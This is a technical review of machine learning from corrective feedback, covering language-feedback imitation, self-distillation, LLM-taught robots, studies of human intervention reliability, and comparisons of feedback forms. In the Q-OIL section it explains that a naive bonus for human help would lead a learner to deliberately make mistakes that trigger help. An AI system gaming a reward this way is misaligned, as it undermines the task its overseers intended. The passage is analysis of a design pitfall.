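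For a student undecided between "left" and "right", an edit to "left" gives gradients of −0.5 and +0.5, almost the same as the teacher model's −0.55 and +0.55. Later in training, the teacher's correction fades as the student's probability of "left" approaches the teacher's 0.9, but the edit keeps pushing it towards 1. The edit also doesn't show which other words would have been just as good.

As with interventions, the unchanged part is ambiguous, because the user may have stopped reading after fixing the day. Heavy rewriting also makes the data off-policy, since most of the words then follow phrases that the student never wrote. A cautious learner can assume only that such a rewrite is better than the draft, as in coactive learning.

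### Learning from written criticism

A reader can also leave the rewriting to the model and just explain the problem, for instance "you didn't mention who won the match". *Imitation learning from language feedback*, or ILF, a method from 2023, turns such comments into training examples:

1. The model writes a first draft.
2. A person criticises it in ordinary language.
3. A language model reads the task, the draft and the criticism, and writes several revisions.
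4. The software selects a revision. For summaries, a language model judges which revision follows the criticism best. For programs, the revision has to pass a set of tests.
5. The original model trains to write the chosen revision from the task alone, without the draft or the criticism.

In its developers' experiments, ILF raised a 6-billion-parameter model's success rate on basic Python problems by 10 percentage points. On summarization, one round of ILF did worse than generating 64 summaries and keeping the one a reward model scored highest, though that method requires generating 64 summaries for every request.

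Each comment applies to a single draft, so ILF, unlike a reward model, needs new human input in every round. One solution is to have another model write the comments. Step 5 is also somewhat wasteful, because the student clones the revision without learning which part of its own draft was wrong.

### The model as its own teacher

*Self-distillation* uses the criticism to locate the fault. A model that has read the criticism can usually see what is wrong with the draft, and it can then act as teacher for the same model without the criticism. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version SDPO:

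1. The student answers a question.
2. Feedback arrives, such as an error message, the results of tests or a comment.
3. The same model reads the question and the feedback, then calculates its probabilities for each token of the *original* answer. It writes nothing new.
4. Training moves the student, which sees only the question, towards those probabilities.

The correction for each token y is the familiar signal, with the feedback f as the only difference between teacher and student:

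signal = log π(y | question, f, text so far) − log π(y | question, text so far)

In one example, the student had to write a short Python function that returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." When the model could see this feedback, its probabilities changed at only a few tokens around the mistake, so the rest of the function received almost no correction.

Training must not change the teacher's probabilities directly, or the two copies could agree by ignoring the feedback. Hübotter and colleagues stop the gradient from passing through the teacher and instead move its parameters slowly toward the student's. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) compares SDPO with a similar method, OPSD, in which the teacher reads a correct solution instead of feedback and its parameters never change.

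On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, which learns only from scores. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. Larger models benefited more, presumably because they make better use of feedback. SDPO can also begin learning on a question the model has never answered correctly, because the error messages show what went wrong, whereas GRPO has nothing to compare when every attempt scores zero. On very hard problems, SDPO was as likely to find a solution as repeated sampling with three times as many attempts.

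When there was no written feedback, Hübotter and colleagues showed the teacher a successful attempt at the same question. SDPO's average accuracy across four sciences and a tool-use test was 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. GRPO did better in biology, where the 8-billion-parameter model scored 59.9% with GRPO and 56.8% with SDPO after five hours.

Feedback does not always help. In *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), a 120-billion-parameter model learned to write fast code for graphics processors. Self-distillation reached 26.3% when the teacher had read the feedback and 30.4% when it had read only the task. The difference is small compared with the variation between runs, but the teacher with feedback did worse in all three. One suggested reason is that the task already provided a detailed numerical score, and a model of that size may have understood its errors without the feedback.

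To test in advance whether a teacher's corrections are sound, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures*, collected right and wrong attempts by the student and checked whether the teacher gave the right ones higher probability. They point out that asking the teacher for the answer proves little when the answer is in its prompt. The teacher distinguished right attempts from wrong ones best after reading two successful attempts and one failure. Training with that combination also beat SDPO on most of their tests.

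### Language models as robot teachers

A robot's teacher can have the same kind of advantage by seeing information that the learner will not have. The natural comparison for a language-model teacher is CEILing, a method for human teachers that Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Correct Me if I am Wrong*. The robot starts with ten demonstrations. A person then watches it work and steers it with a gamepad when it goes wrong. If steering is too difficult, the person presses a button that marks the robot's actions as bad until they press it again.

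Training ignores the bad actions, imitates the robot's other actions and gives extra weight to the corrections. The button matters because other methods that imitate the robot's own actions, such as IWR, would also copy the failures that the teacher couldn't fix. Twelve people took part in the study, which used four simulated tasks. After 100 episodes, or about 20 minutes, the robot succeeded 90% to 94% of the time, compared with 80% to 92% for IWR. The teachers had corrected between 14% and 21% of its steps.

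Werner, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Interactive Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, replaced the person with a language model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. Their robot needs feedback 20 times a second, which is too fast for a large language model. Their method, LLM-iTeach, therefore has the model write a program before training starts. The program reads the exact positions of objects from the simulator and calculates a movement, while the learner relies on a camera. If the learner's movement is within 20 degrees of the program's, the program labels it "good" and the learner continues. Otherwise, the program's movement replaces it and serves as a correction.

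The table shows success rates on the four tasks from the CEILing study.

| Task | Human teacher, 100 episodes | LLM-iTeach, 100 episodes | LLM-iTeach, 400 episodes | The program itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a button | 94% | 88% | 94% | 86% |
| Close a microwave | 92% | 70% | 82% | 76% |
| Unplug a charger | 90% | 86% | 95% | 95% |
| Take the lid off a saucepan | 91% | 96% | 100% | 99% |

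With equal amounts of training, the human-taught learner did better on three of the four tasks. But the program can keep teaching indefinitely, and after 400 episodes its learner did at least as well as the human-taught one on every task except the microwave. On two tasks, the program's learner did clearly better than the program itself.

The comparison is not quite fair to the human teachers. Werner and colleagues took the human results from the earlier paper, and their robot could move its hand but not rotate it, so it had four numbers to learn instead of seven. Interaction also contributed less than it appears to from the table. A learner that only cloned the program's recordings averaged 85% after 100 episodes, the same as LLM-iTeach. After 400 episodes, it averaged 88% and LLM-iTeach averaged 93%.

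On harder tasks, the learner was much less successful than the program it learned from. The program stacked three blocks in 36% of attempts, but the learner did so in only 10%. The method also depends on exact object positions, which aren't available in a real kitchen.

### What else the student learns

The microwave results show how a teacher's mistake limits its student. Pushing any part of the door would close it, but the language model's program always aimed for the handle, and the robot often couldn't reach the required position. People in the CEILing study weren't restricted to the handle. Because LLM-iTeach corrects every movement that differs too much from the program's, it would also correct a learner that found it easier to push another part of the door.

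A language-model teacher also has biases unrelated to the task, such as towards certain phrases or bulleted lists. Distillation treats all differences between teacher and student alike, so the student learns these biases too. Moeini, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation*, tried to transfer only the effect of criticism. A separate judge model writes comments on the student's answer, and the teacher calculates its probabilities without the comments and then with them. A bias towards bulleted lists should affect both calculations, so comparing them largely removes it.

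The obvious way to compare the two is to subtract their logarithms, but this overrates tiny probabilities. If the comments raise one token from 0.01 to 0.02 and another from 0.40 to 0.60, the differences in logarithms are 0.69 and 0.41, so the unlikely token appears to have gained more. Moeini and colleagues instead divide an increase by the distance that was left to 1, and a decrease by the distance to 0. The scores are then 0.01/0.99 = 0.01 and 0.20/0.60 = 0.33. The student's new target is

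target_i ∝ p_i · exp(β · score_i)

where β sets the strength of the correction. A token whose score is zero keeps its place relative to the others, however much the teacher likes it.

They also train on some answers that the teacher writes after reading the comments. Without these, a suggestion can have no effect because the student never reaches the point where it applies. In a test of an embodied planner's behaviour, the full method passed 82.1% of the time, compared with 73.7% for SDPO. In chemistry it scored 50.2% against 35.9%, but in biology, materials science and tool use the differences were within the margin of error. In a separate experiment on tool use, raising the share of teacher-written answers above a quarter brought no further gain and lowered the student's scores in all four sciences.

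The largest difference came in a test with 20 fictional facts. Only the judge was given them, and it could pass them on only through its comments. The student's accuracy rose from 2.8% to 98.3%, compared with 61.0% for SDPO. A student can therefore learn facts its teacher doesn't have, as long as the judge's comments contain them. Since these facts were invented, a student would presumably learn a judge's mistakes just as easily.

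## How reliable are people's corrections?

Algorithms that learn from interventions usually assume that people intervene when the learner needs help and only then, that each correction is close to the best action, and that people's standards stay the same as the learner improves. HG-DAgger relies on the second and third assumptions because it combines the labels from every takeover into one dataset. Methods that also imitate the robot's unassisted actions rely on the first because they treat a lack of intervention as approval. Experiments with people cast doubt on all three assumptions, although some of these experiments have flaws.

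### Supervising a good robot and a poor one

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm onto a different path at any time. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of attempts for half of the participants and in 25% for the other half. In half of the planned failures, the arm headed for a hole of the wrong colour, and in the rest it missed the holes.

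The arm also moved in one of three ways, with ten people for each combination of skill and motion. *Predictable* motion took a short, efficient path. *Legible* motion exaggerated its direction so that an observer could tell early which hole the arm was heading for. *Illegible* motion started towards holes other than its target. The arm followed preset paths and everyone received the full bonus, but participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that each success would earn them extra pay.

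Wang and colleagues report that people failed to correct 11.3% of the poor robot's failures but only 2.8% of the good robot's. People also needlessly corrected 9.8% of the good robot's successes, compared with 2.0% of the poor robot's. The researchers had expected people instead to trust the good robot too much and miss its failures, and to distrust the poor robot and correct it needlessly. They suggest that people hold a good robot to a high standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. The type of motion made no significant difference to how accurately people judged whether the robot needed correcting.

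However, these percentages don't match the correction counts in the same paper. The 30 people with the poor robot saw 1,440 planned failures and 480 planned successes. If they had missed 11.3% of the failures and needlessly corrected 2.0% of the successes, they would have made about 1,290 corrections, but the paper lists 1,411. For the good robot, the same calculation gives about 610, but the paper lists 539.

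The counts fit much better if the labels of the measures were swapped, so that 11.3% is the share of *uncorrected attempts* that failed and 2.0% is the share of *corrections* that were needless. The rates of missed failures are then 4.1% for the poor robot and 7.1% for the good one, figures the paper gives under another label, and the poor robot's total comes to about 1,410. On this reading, people missed more of the good robot's failures, as the researchers had first expected, and needlessly corrected about 6% of successes with either robot. The difference in missed failures shrank with practice. Without each person's first eight attempts, the rates were 3.1% and 4.0%, which was no longer a significant difference.

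On either reading, people caught at least 88% of the failures, so the absence of a correction is some evidence that an attempt succeeded. How strong that evidence is depends on the robot. If the labels were swapped, 11.3% of the poor robot's uncorrected attempts were failures, compared with 2.8% of the good robot's, because the poor robot fails more often and so leaves more failures for people to overlook.

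The results on timing don't depend on these labels. When the motion was predictable or legible, people stepped in earlier with the good robot. With legible motion, an average of 16% of the planned path remained when they corrected the good robot, compared with 4% for the poor one. The statistical test treated all 1,950 corrections as independent, although they came from only 60 people, so it overstates how certain this difference is.

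Wang and colleagues also tested the common assumption that people who push a robot arm trade precision against effort. They measured effort by the turning force the person applied over the whole correction, and precision by how close the gripper ended up to the right position and angle. More effort went with more precision in all six groups, but only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.01 and 0.18 (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation was weakest for the poor robot with legible motion and strongest for the poor robot with predictable motion. The difference between these two groups was the only one of the 11 listed comparisons to reach the usual threshold for significance, so it could be due to chance. With correlations this weak, an algorithm can infer very little about a correction's precision from how hard the person worked.

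### People react to stalls

In the *Q-OIL* study, eight people with teleoperation experience supervised a simulated robot arm as it trained on three tasks. Humans controlled the arm for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 recorded steps. To estimate how well the arm was doing at each step, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate reference policy and critic for each task, with a reward only for success. V\*(s) is the value that this reference assigns to state s, and Q\*(s, a) is the value it assigns to taking action a in that state.

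Many simulated teachers step in when the learner's current action is bad. If people did the same, the robot's actions should have had lower values than usual, relative to the reference policy's, at the moments when people took over. They were about the same as at other times. The difference was in *progress* over the last k steps:

progress = V\*(now) − V\*(k steps ago)

Progress was lower before takeovers for every participant. This may be partly because participants were instructed to step in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. But people in other studies describe similar cues. Participants in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) said they watched for the robot stopping, slowing down or returning to places it had already explored.

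Experience affects how long people wait before stepping in. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people the same four recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels, and let each person step in once per recording. The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 people with some background in robotics and the 5 experienced operators. Novices reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot stuck near a wall, while more experienced people gave the robot time to free itself. An algorithm that treats every uncorrected step as approved would therefore learn different things from novices than from more experienced people, even when the robot behaved identically.

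### Most corrections help, but many do not

*Q-OIL* also used Q\* to compare each person's action with the one the robot would have taken. Depending on the participant, the human action had the higher value in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Choosing between the two actions at random would give 50%.

To measure how far the actions fell short of the best ones, the researchers converted values into time. When the only reward is 1 for success, and each step of delay multiplies its value by γ, success after n steps is worth γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, a value of 0.82 means success is about 20 steps away, and a value of 0.55 means about 60. An action's score is the number of steps to success after that action divided by the number after the best action. If the best action leaves 20 steps and the chosen action leaves 60, the score is 3. Interventions averaged 3.16, and people's recorded demonstrations averaged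 1.91. By a similar measure, 83% of takeovers made slower progress than the reference policy, and 30% left the robot further from success than when they began.

These figures depend on the reference, which is a learned estimate. It scores an action by how soon the *reference policy* would succeed afterwards. If a person begins to grasp an object from the left, but the reference policy learned to grasp it from the right, the critic may give the person's action a low value because it has little data on what follows. The average of 3.16 also seems high for actions that each last one time step. A few dropped objects or errors in the critic could have raised it. The reference also doesn't account for other things people may care about, such as moving gently.

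Slow corrections can still be good enough to complete a task. In *Mulligan* (2026), an operator watched a robot collect training data on three real tasks and could take over whenever it failed. Together they completed 98% of 1,009 episodes. This suggests that a robot can be useful while it learns, but a method that copies the operator's actions exactly will also copy the slow ones.

Some errors come from the robot's body rather than the person's judgment. Pushing a robot's arm can change features that the person meant to leave alone, as in the cup example. Taking over a humanoid robot is itself difficult. *ROVE* (2026) treats such takeovers as a mixture of good and bad actions. It cites work in which takeovers began with sudden jumps because the positions of the operator and the robot's hand did not match.

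### Does the standard change as the learner improves?

In MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment, people scored the virtual dog relative to what they had come to expect of it. People may also decide when to intervene based on what they expect. The earlier corrections of the good robot arm suggest this, but the robot arm experiment compared different people working with robots of fixed skill, so it doesn't show how one person's standard changes during training.

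In the *Q-OIL* study, where the learners changed during training, people's corrections often disagreed with the robot's final policy. In the same states, that policy chose actions with values at least as high as those of the corrections. Since people and robots both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time, the researchers think they had often settled on different solutions, such as grasping an object from opposite sides. A supervisor sees only what the robot does and can't tell which solution it is about to adopt, so a robot that strictly imitates the corrections can learn a mixture of both.

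People intervene less as training goes on. Ai and colleagues had three people with different amounts of experience teach a robot to hang up a mug. Over three rounds of correction, the cumulative share of time under human control fell from 16.1% to 11.8% for one operator, 34.6% to 19.9% for another and 16.4% to 14.7% for the third. As with the decline in scores, the learner's improvement may not be the only reason, since operators may also become less strict. Researchers could test this with recordings like those in the tunnel study, by showing the same person the same mistake early and late in training.

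### Late, tired and accidental corrections

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, noticed several kinds of delay in a person supervising their simulated robots. Sometimes the supervisor didn't react in time. At other times they saw a mistake developing and waited in case the robot recovered, and in some cases they took over too late to prevent a crash. In the researchers' experiments, training on delayed interventions was less effective overall than training on prompt ones, because late takeovers show even less of how to avoid mistakes.

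To fix this, they ask the supervisor how late each intervention was, which can be done after all the data has been collected. They assume that a person steps in when the robot's errors over a recent period add up to more than some threshold, and that distraction raises the threshold. Suppose a distracted supervisor with a threshold of 5 steps in during one stretch of driving, while an attentive one with a threshold of 2 watches another stretch and does nothing. The errors must add up to more than 5 in the first stretch and less than 2 in the second, so the algorithm can treat the first as worse. If only the attentive supervisor had stepped in, the total would be below 5 in the first stretch and above 2 in the second, and the algorithm couldn't tell which was worse.

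The method learns a penalty for each action from these comparisons and trains the policy both to avoid heavily penalized actions and to imitate the corrections. Zhu and colleagues report fewer crashes than with methods that ignore delay. The method relies on people knowing roughly how slow they were.

People are more likely to give corrections late when their attention is divided. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, participants classified objects while supervising the robot and found it hard to do both. They said alerts reduced the need for constant monitoring, especially when they were busy. Requests from a robot-gated method could help in the same way.

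The control device also matters, particularly for fine work. *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026) compared a keyboard, a virtual-reality controller and a second arm that the operator moves by hand while the robot copies it. Data collection was fastest with the second arm, and its advantage was larger in a Tower of Hanoi task, which needs precision, than in sorting cubes. The researchers, who designed the second arm themselves, say the virtual-reality controller tires operators because their hands have nothing to rest against, and the keyboard makes small adjustments awkward.

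A learner can also try to undo predictable errors in the corrections before it trains on them. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, assumed that drivers react late and then overreact. Their system controls a car's speed on a familiar route. When the driver presses a pedal, it adjusts the plan for the next trip as follows:

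1. It stretches the driver's correction backwards along the road by half its length, or by at most three seconds of driving. A correction that lasted from the 100-metre mark to the 140-metre mark would then start at 80 metres.
2. It averages the driver's speed with its own plan. If the plan was 70 km/h and the driver went at 90, the new target is 80.
3. It smooths the result so that the speed doesn't jump.

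In a driving simulator, 40 of 43 participants preferred the resulting speeds to those of a system that didn't learn. The share of driving time affected by interventions fell from 55% to 23%. Everyone tried the non-learning system first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The study also didn't include a system that copied drivers' speeds exactly, so it can't show whether shifting and averaging those speeds was worthwhile. When some drivers pressed a pedal by accident, the system learned from that too, and they found it difficult and irritating to correct.

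### A bonus for following the person

If corrections are often slow or aim for a different solution, the learner shouldn't treat them as the right answer. *Q-OIL* treats them as suggestions about what to try. The robot learns by reinforcement from a reward for success, and each action a person takes during an intervention earns a small bonus. The policy also imitates those actions, but with a low weight of about 0.1.

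Simply adding a bonus for human help would backfire. A critic's estimate of the next state's value counts towards the value of the action that led there, so a bonus that raises the estimate also raises the action's value. That action is often the mistake that made the person step in, so the robot would learn to make mistakes that lead to human help.

Suppose a car can drift towards the edge of the road, where a person takes over, or stay in its lane. Let each step of delay multiply values by 0.9, and let the bonus be 0.5. After the person's correction, the car is in a state worth 0.4, measured by its prospects of finishing the drive. Staying in lane leads to a state worth 0.7. With a single critic, the values are

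- the person's correction: 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.86
- drifting: 0.9 × 0.86 = 0.77
- staying in lane: 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63

Drifting looks better than staying in lane only because of the bonus. Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. The *task critic* never sees the bonus, so it values the correction at 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The *optimistic critic* adds the bonus to the action that earned it but takes the value of the next state from the task critic:

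optimistic value = reward + bonus + 0.9 × task value of the next state

The correction is still worth 0.86, which makes the policy more likely to try it. Drifting is now worth 0.9 × 0.36 = 0.32, less than staying in lane. As people intervene less, a smaller share of the training data carries a bonus, and the two critics' estimates gradually converge.

In simulation, success with two separate critics hardly changed as the researchers varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5, but success with a single critic fell as the bonus grew. In a navigation problem on a 20-by-20 grid, a single critic spread the bonus to every place the robot had visited, and the robot got stuck.

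When four people supervised training on two simulated tasks, Q-OIL succeeded more often than all the other methods tested. HG-DAgger learned something but relied too much on imitating the corrections, according to the researchers. On three tasks with a real arm, Q-OIL's success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of the other methods, and it required almost 30% less human effort.

Q-OIL also improved a large pretrained model that controlled two arms. The comparison method combined reinforcement learning with imitation of the corrections but gave no bonus. Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of attempts, while the comparison method never did. When pouring coffee beans from a test tube, Q-OIL succeeded in 70% of attempts and the comparison method in 30%, but each method had only ten attempts. A single person supervised the training on the real single-arm tasks,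 so it is unclear how much the gains depend on the supervisor.

### Learning from when people step in

The timing of a takeover can help a robot work out what the person wants. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a block towards two holes, A and B, and the person grabs the arm after eight seconds. If they wanted the block in A, the arm would still look on course, and perhaps only 2% of people would step in at that moment. If they wanted it in B, the error would already be visible, and 10% might. The timing therefore makes B five times as likely as A, if both were equally likely beforehand.

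Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested this idea on data from 120 people who had supervised the same shape-placing task. A neural network learned to predict when people would step in from seven features of the arm's motion, such as how directly it was heading for the hole. Another model guessed the goal from where the person first grabbed the arm and which way they pulled. The researchers then multiplied the probability from timing, raised to the power 0.8, by the probability from the pull, raised to the power 0.2. In the example, if the pull had favoured A by two to one, the combined odds would still favour B by 5^0.8 × 0.5^0.2, or about three to one.

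For corrections in the first 90% of the arm's path, the combined model identified the goal better than either timing or the pull alone. This could let a robot start helping before the person has finished the correction. Timing added nothing once the person had let go of the arm, because by then the arm's position was almost enough to identify the goal.

People stepped in late, which limits the benefit of using timing. Only 6.5% of corrections came in the first 70% of the path, and about three quarters came in the last tenth. When the researchers included those late corrections, using the timing and the pull together gave worse inferences than using the pull alone.

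Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turned 876 corrections from the same data into preferences. For the part after the takeover, they assumed the person preferred the corrected path to the one the robot had planned, and compared the paths either as wholes or at 30 matching points. For the part before the takeover, they tried two assumptions. One was that the robot's performance got steadily worse, so each moment was better than the next. If a car was 10, 30 and 60 centimetres off course at successive moments before a takeover, this gives a preference for 10 over 30 and another for 30 over 60. The other was that performance improved up to a peak, whose timing the algorithm estimated, and then got worse.

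A neural network learned a value function from each set of preferences. The researchers then tested whether these values could identify the right hole and predict how soon the person would step in. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

| Assumption behind the preferences | Error in identifying the goal (KL divergence) | Error in predicting the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected path beats planned path, compared as wholes | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
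| Corrected path beats planned path, point by point | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Steady decline before the takeover | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Rise to a peak, then decline | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

Comparing the corrected path point by point worked best for identifying the goal, while the decline in value before the takeover best predicted when the person would take over. A model that kept both kinds of value did well on both tests, and it still did well on people whose corrections it had not trained on.

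Steady decline worked better than a peak, which is a little surprising because a robot often does well for a while before it goes wrong. Assuming steady decline may be adequate for a short movement but much less so for a long drive. The test of identifying the goal also needs some caution, because training used the true goals as well as the preferences. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet trained a robot on these values, so it is unclear whether they reduce the number of corrections a robot needs.

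### What simulated teachers miss

Training with people is slow, so researchers often test their algorithms on simulated teachers. The scripted teacher in the CLIC experiments, for example, responded to single actions and added random noise to its corrections. Real people tend to wait until progress stalls, and they may be pursuing a different solution. They also disagree about what counts as an improvement.

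*Q-OIL* builds a simulated teacher from its observations. This teacher is more likely to step in when progress over the last k steps falls below a threshold, with both k and the threshold chosen to fit the human data. Its corrections come from a partly trained policy that succeeds only 50% to 70% of the time. The paper compares this teacher with one that reacts to single bad actions and another that steps in at random, as often as people do. The table shows how well each teacher predicted human interventions not used in the fitting.

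| Simulated teacher steps in | Share of its interventions that matched a human one | Share of human interventions it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| When progress stalls | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| After a bad action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| At random | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Even the best of the three simulated teachers was wrong about most of the moments it picked, but a simulated teacher can still be useful if it shows which algorithms work better with people. The researchers ranked six algorithms by their final success with four human supervisors on two tasks, then repeated the ranking with each simulated teacher. The ranking with the progress-based teacher matched the human one exactly, a rank correlation of 1.0. The other two rankings matched less well. The teacher that reacted to bad actions favoured HG-DAgger, while random interventions favoured a reinforcement learning method that did poorly with real people.

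If every order were equally likely, a perfect match would happen by chance once in 720 tries. But this was a single ranking on two simulated tasks, and the human data used to fit the teacher came from the same family of tasks. The success rates could also differ even though the order matched.

The progress-based teacher may not suit other kinds of tasks. The drivers in the study by Schwager and colleagues often stepped in while the car was making steady progress, because they wanted a different speed. A simulated teacher that stepped in only when progress stalled would not have made those corrections.

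## Which form teaches most for the teacher's effort?

To compare forms of feedback as different as "use 1.5", "1.2 is better than 1.0" and "avoid doors", we need a common measure of how much each one helps the learner. Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa proposed one in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*. They convert every piece of feedback into a penalty for each action the learner could have taken.

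### A loss over actions

An action label gives a penalty of 0 to the teacher's action and 100 to every other action. The correction "avoid doors" gives 0 to every path that stays further from the doors than the learner's path did, and 100 to the rest. After a comparison, an action's penalty is its distance from the preferred option minus its distance from the rejected one, so the preferred option has the lowest penalty. The learner then trains on a margin loss like ICoPro's, with these penalties as the margins.

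The penalties stand in for the teacher's real loss, which nobody can write down. The quantity α measures how well they do so. It is the smallest share of the possible improvement that the learner gets, in any round, by switching to the action with the lowest penalty. Suppose the real loss of a steering angle a is (a − 1.5)² and the learner steers 1.0, so it can reduce its loss by at most 0.25. The correction "use 1.5" achieves the full reduction, a share of 1. "1.2 is better than 1.0" lowers the loss to 0.09, a share of 0.64. "Steer more", with a step of 0.1, lowers it to 0.16, a share of 0.36. In coactive learning, κ played the same role.

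A bound on the learner's regret follows in four steps:

1. A standard online learning algorithm keeps the total penalty over T rounds below C√T, where C is a constant.
2. If the penalties are steep enough, switching to the favoured action reduces the real loss by no more than it reduces the penalty. The total real improvement that the learner missed by not switching is therefore also below C√T.
3. By the definition of α, that missed improvement is at least α times the total regret.
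4. Dividing by α gives a total regret of at most C√T/α, or C/(α√T) per round.

With C = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the bound on average regret is 0.02 for a teacher with α = 0.5 and 0.1 for one with α = 0.1. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so the second teacher needs 25 times as many rounds to reach the same guarantee. If the first teacher takes ten seconds per correction, the second has to give one every 0.4 seconds to reach that guarantee in the same time.

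The designer can make the penalties steep by choosing large numbers. It is harder to ensure that some policy fits nearly all the feedback. If none does, the total in step 1 can grow in proportion to T and the bound becomes useless, as it does with the simplest loss for coactive learning. α must also stay above zero, so strictly the guarantee doesn't cover feedback that makes the action worse or brings no improvement. For example, with a step of 0.2, "steer more" at 1.45 moves the wheel to 1.65, which is worse than before. A comparison brings no improvement when the teacher prefers the learner's own choice.

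Schmittle and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate α for a real teacher, because that requires the loss that the teacher can't state. The theory explains why learning from vague corrections takes more rounds, but ranking the forms of feedback requires experiments.

### Counting corrections in simulation

Schmittle and colleagues simulated a small racing car that had to follow set routes through three houses. At each step it chose from 64 paths, each a metre long. Scripted teachers gave feedback to make it avoid doors in one house, avoid stairs and keep right in another, and avoid stairs and chairs in the third. They gave action labels, comparisons between the learner's path and a random one, or remarks such as "avoid doors".

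Action labels needed the fewest corrections in every house, while the order of comparisons and remarks varied between houses. But a label that picks one of 64 paths carries six bits of information, while a comparison carries one, and a scripted teacher gives either without effort. A person might take much longer to find the best of 64 paths than to compare two.

How well the car drove also depended on the teacher's strictness. The scripted teachers corrected the learner only when its loss passed a threshold. A low threshold led to more corrections and better driving. With a high threshold, the car followed the route but ignored the stairs and chairs.

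Metz and colleagues compared six forms of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. They used ten simulated environments, including walking robots and highway driving. They generated 10,000 items of each form and trained a separate reward model on each set. A learner then used each reward model for reinforcement learning.

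Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally worked best, though demonstrations worked best for a swimming robot. Ordinary comparisons, the usual choice for language models, had no general advantage. Noise reduced the accuracy of reward models most when they were trained on ratings or comparisons, and less when they were trained on descriptions. Moderate noise sometimes improved the behaviour of learners trained on corrections, perhaps because it stopped the reward model from giving too much weight to small differences.

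Metz and colleagues also averaged the six reward models. The combination matched the best single form on one running robot, but on a two-legged walker it did only as well as the average single form, and sometimes worse. Their preliminary tests suggest that a few well-chosen forms work better together than all six.

The strong result for descriptions is weak evidence about human teachers, because the software sorted states and actions into 10,000 clusters and labelled each with its average true reward, which no person could do. CLIC's tests also used scripted teachers, but with a form of feedback that people can give. In those tests, directions alone worked nearly as well as accurate actions.

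Giving every form the same number of items also hides the difference in effort, and studies with people often do this too. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) allowed each person six interactions per method, which could be six demonstrations or two each of demonstrations, corrections and preferences.

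### What people find easy

*Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) measured effort directly. Its 144 participants either taught a simulated spacecraft to land or helped caption photographs. Each tried four forms of feedback: showing the answer, giving a thumbs up or down, choosing the better of two options, and marking the best part of an attempt or the part of a photograph that best justified a caption.

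In both tasks, people found marking the best part the most tiring and frustrating form of feedback. In the landing task, they took longer to compare two videos than to demonstrate a landing by flying the craft themselves or to give a thumbs up or down, and they felt less confident about the comparison. They liked demonstrating most, then comparing, thumbs and marking. In the caption task, they liked thumbs most, then comparing, demonstrating and marking.

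These results conflict with the idea that demonstrations take the most effort from a teacher and comparisons the least. However, the landing task needed only four keys, and Koppol and colleagues measured how people felt about their feedback but did not train a learner on it.

Guiding a real robot arm by hand takes more physical effort than answering questions. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people who answered preference questions rated the physical demand at 3.8 on a standard workload questionnaire, while people who gave corrective demonstrations by hand rated it at 31.7. Each group had 12 people, and the researchers found no sign that the questions took more mental effort. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (2013), five people could either move a robot arm or choose a better path from a list on a screen. On average they used the list three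 times and moved the arm twice, and the list was popular for the easier tasks.

Suggesting an action can also be easier than judging one. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, asked 20 students to help a simulated car rock its way out of a valley. Ten told it to go left or right, and the other ten marked its last action as good or bad. The suggestions were about twice as accurate as the marks. People also gave suggestions nearly twice as often as marks, although with so few participants that difference could be due to chance.

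Timing probably explains part of the gap in accuracy. The car needs to accelerate in one direction for a while, so "left" is usually still right even if it arrives a moment late. An untrained car changes its action almost at random, so a late "good" may reward the wrong action. The students had also heard the correct strategy beforehand, which made suggestions easy.

Scores can also be inconsistent. The eight participants in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) often gave different ratings to attempts that had earned similar rewards, but learners trained on those ratings did only slightly worse than learners trained on simulated ratings.

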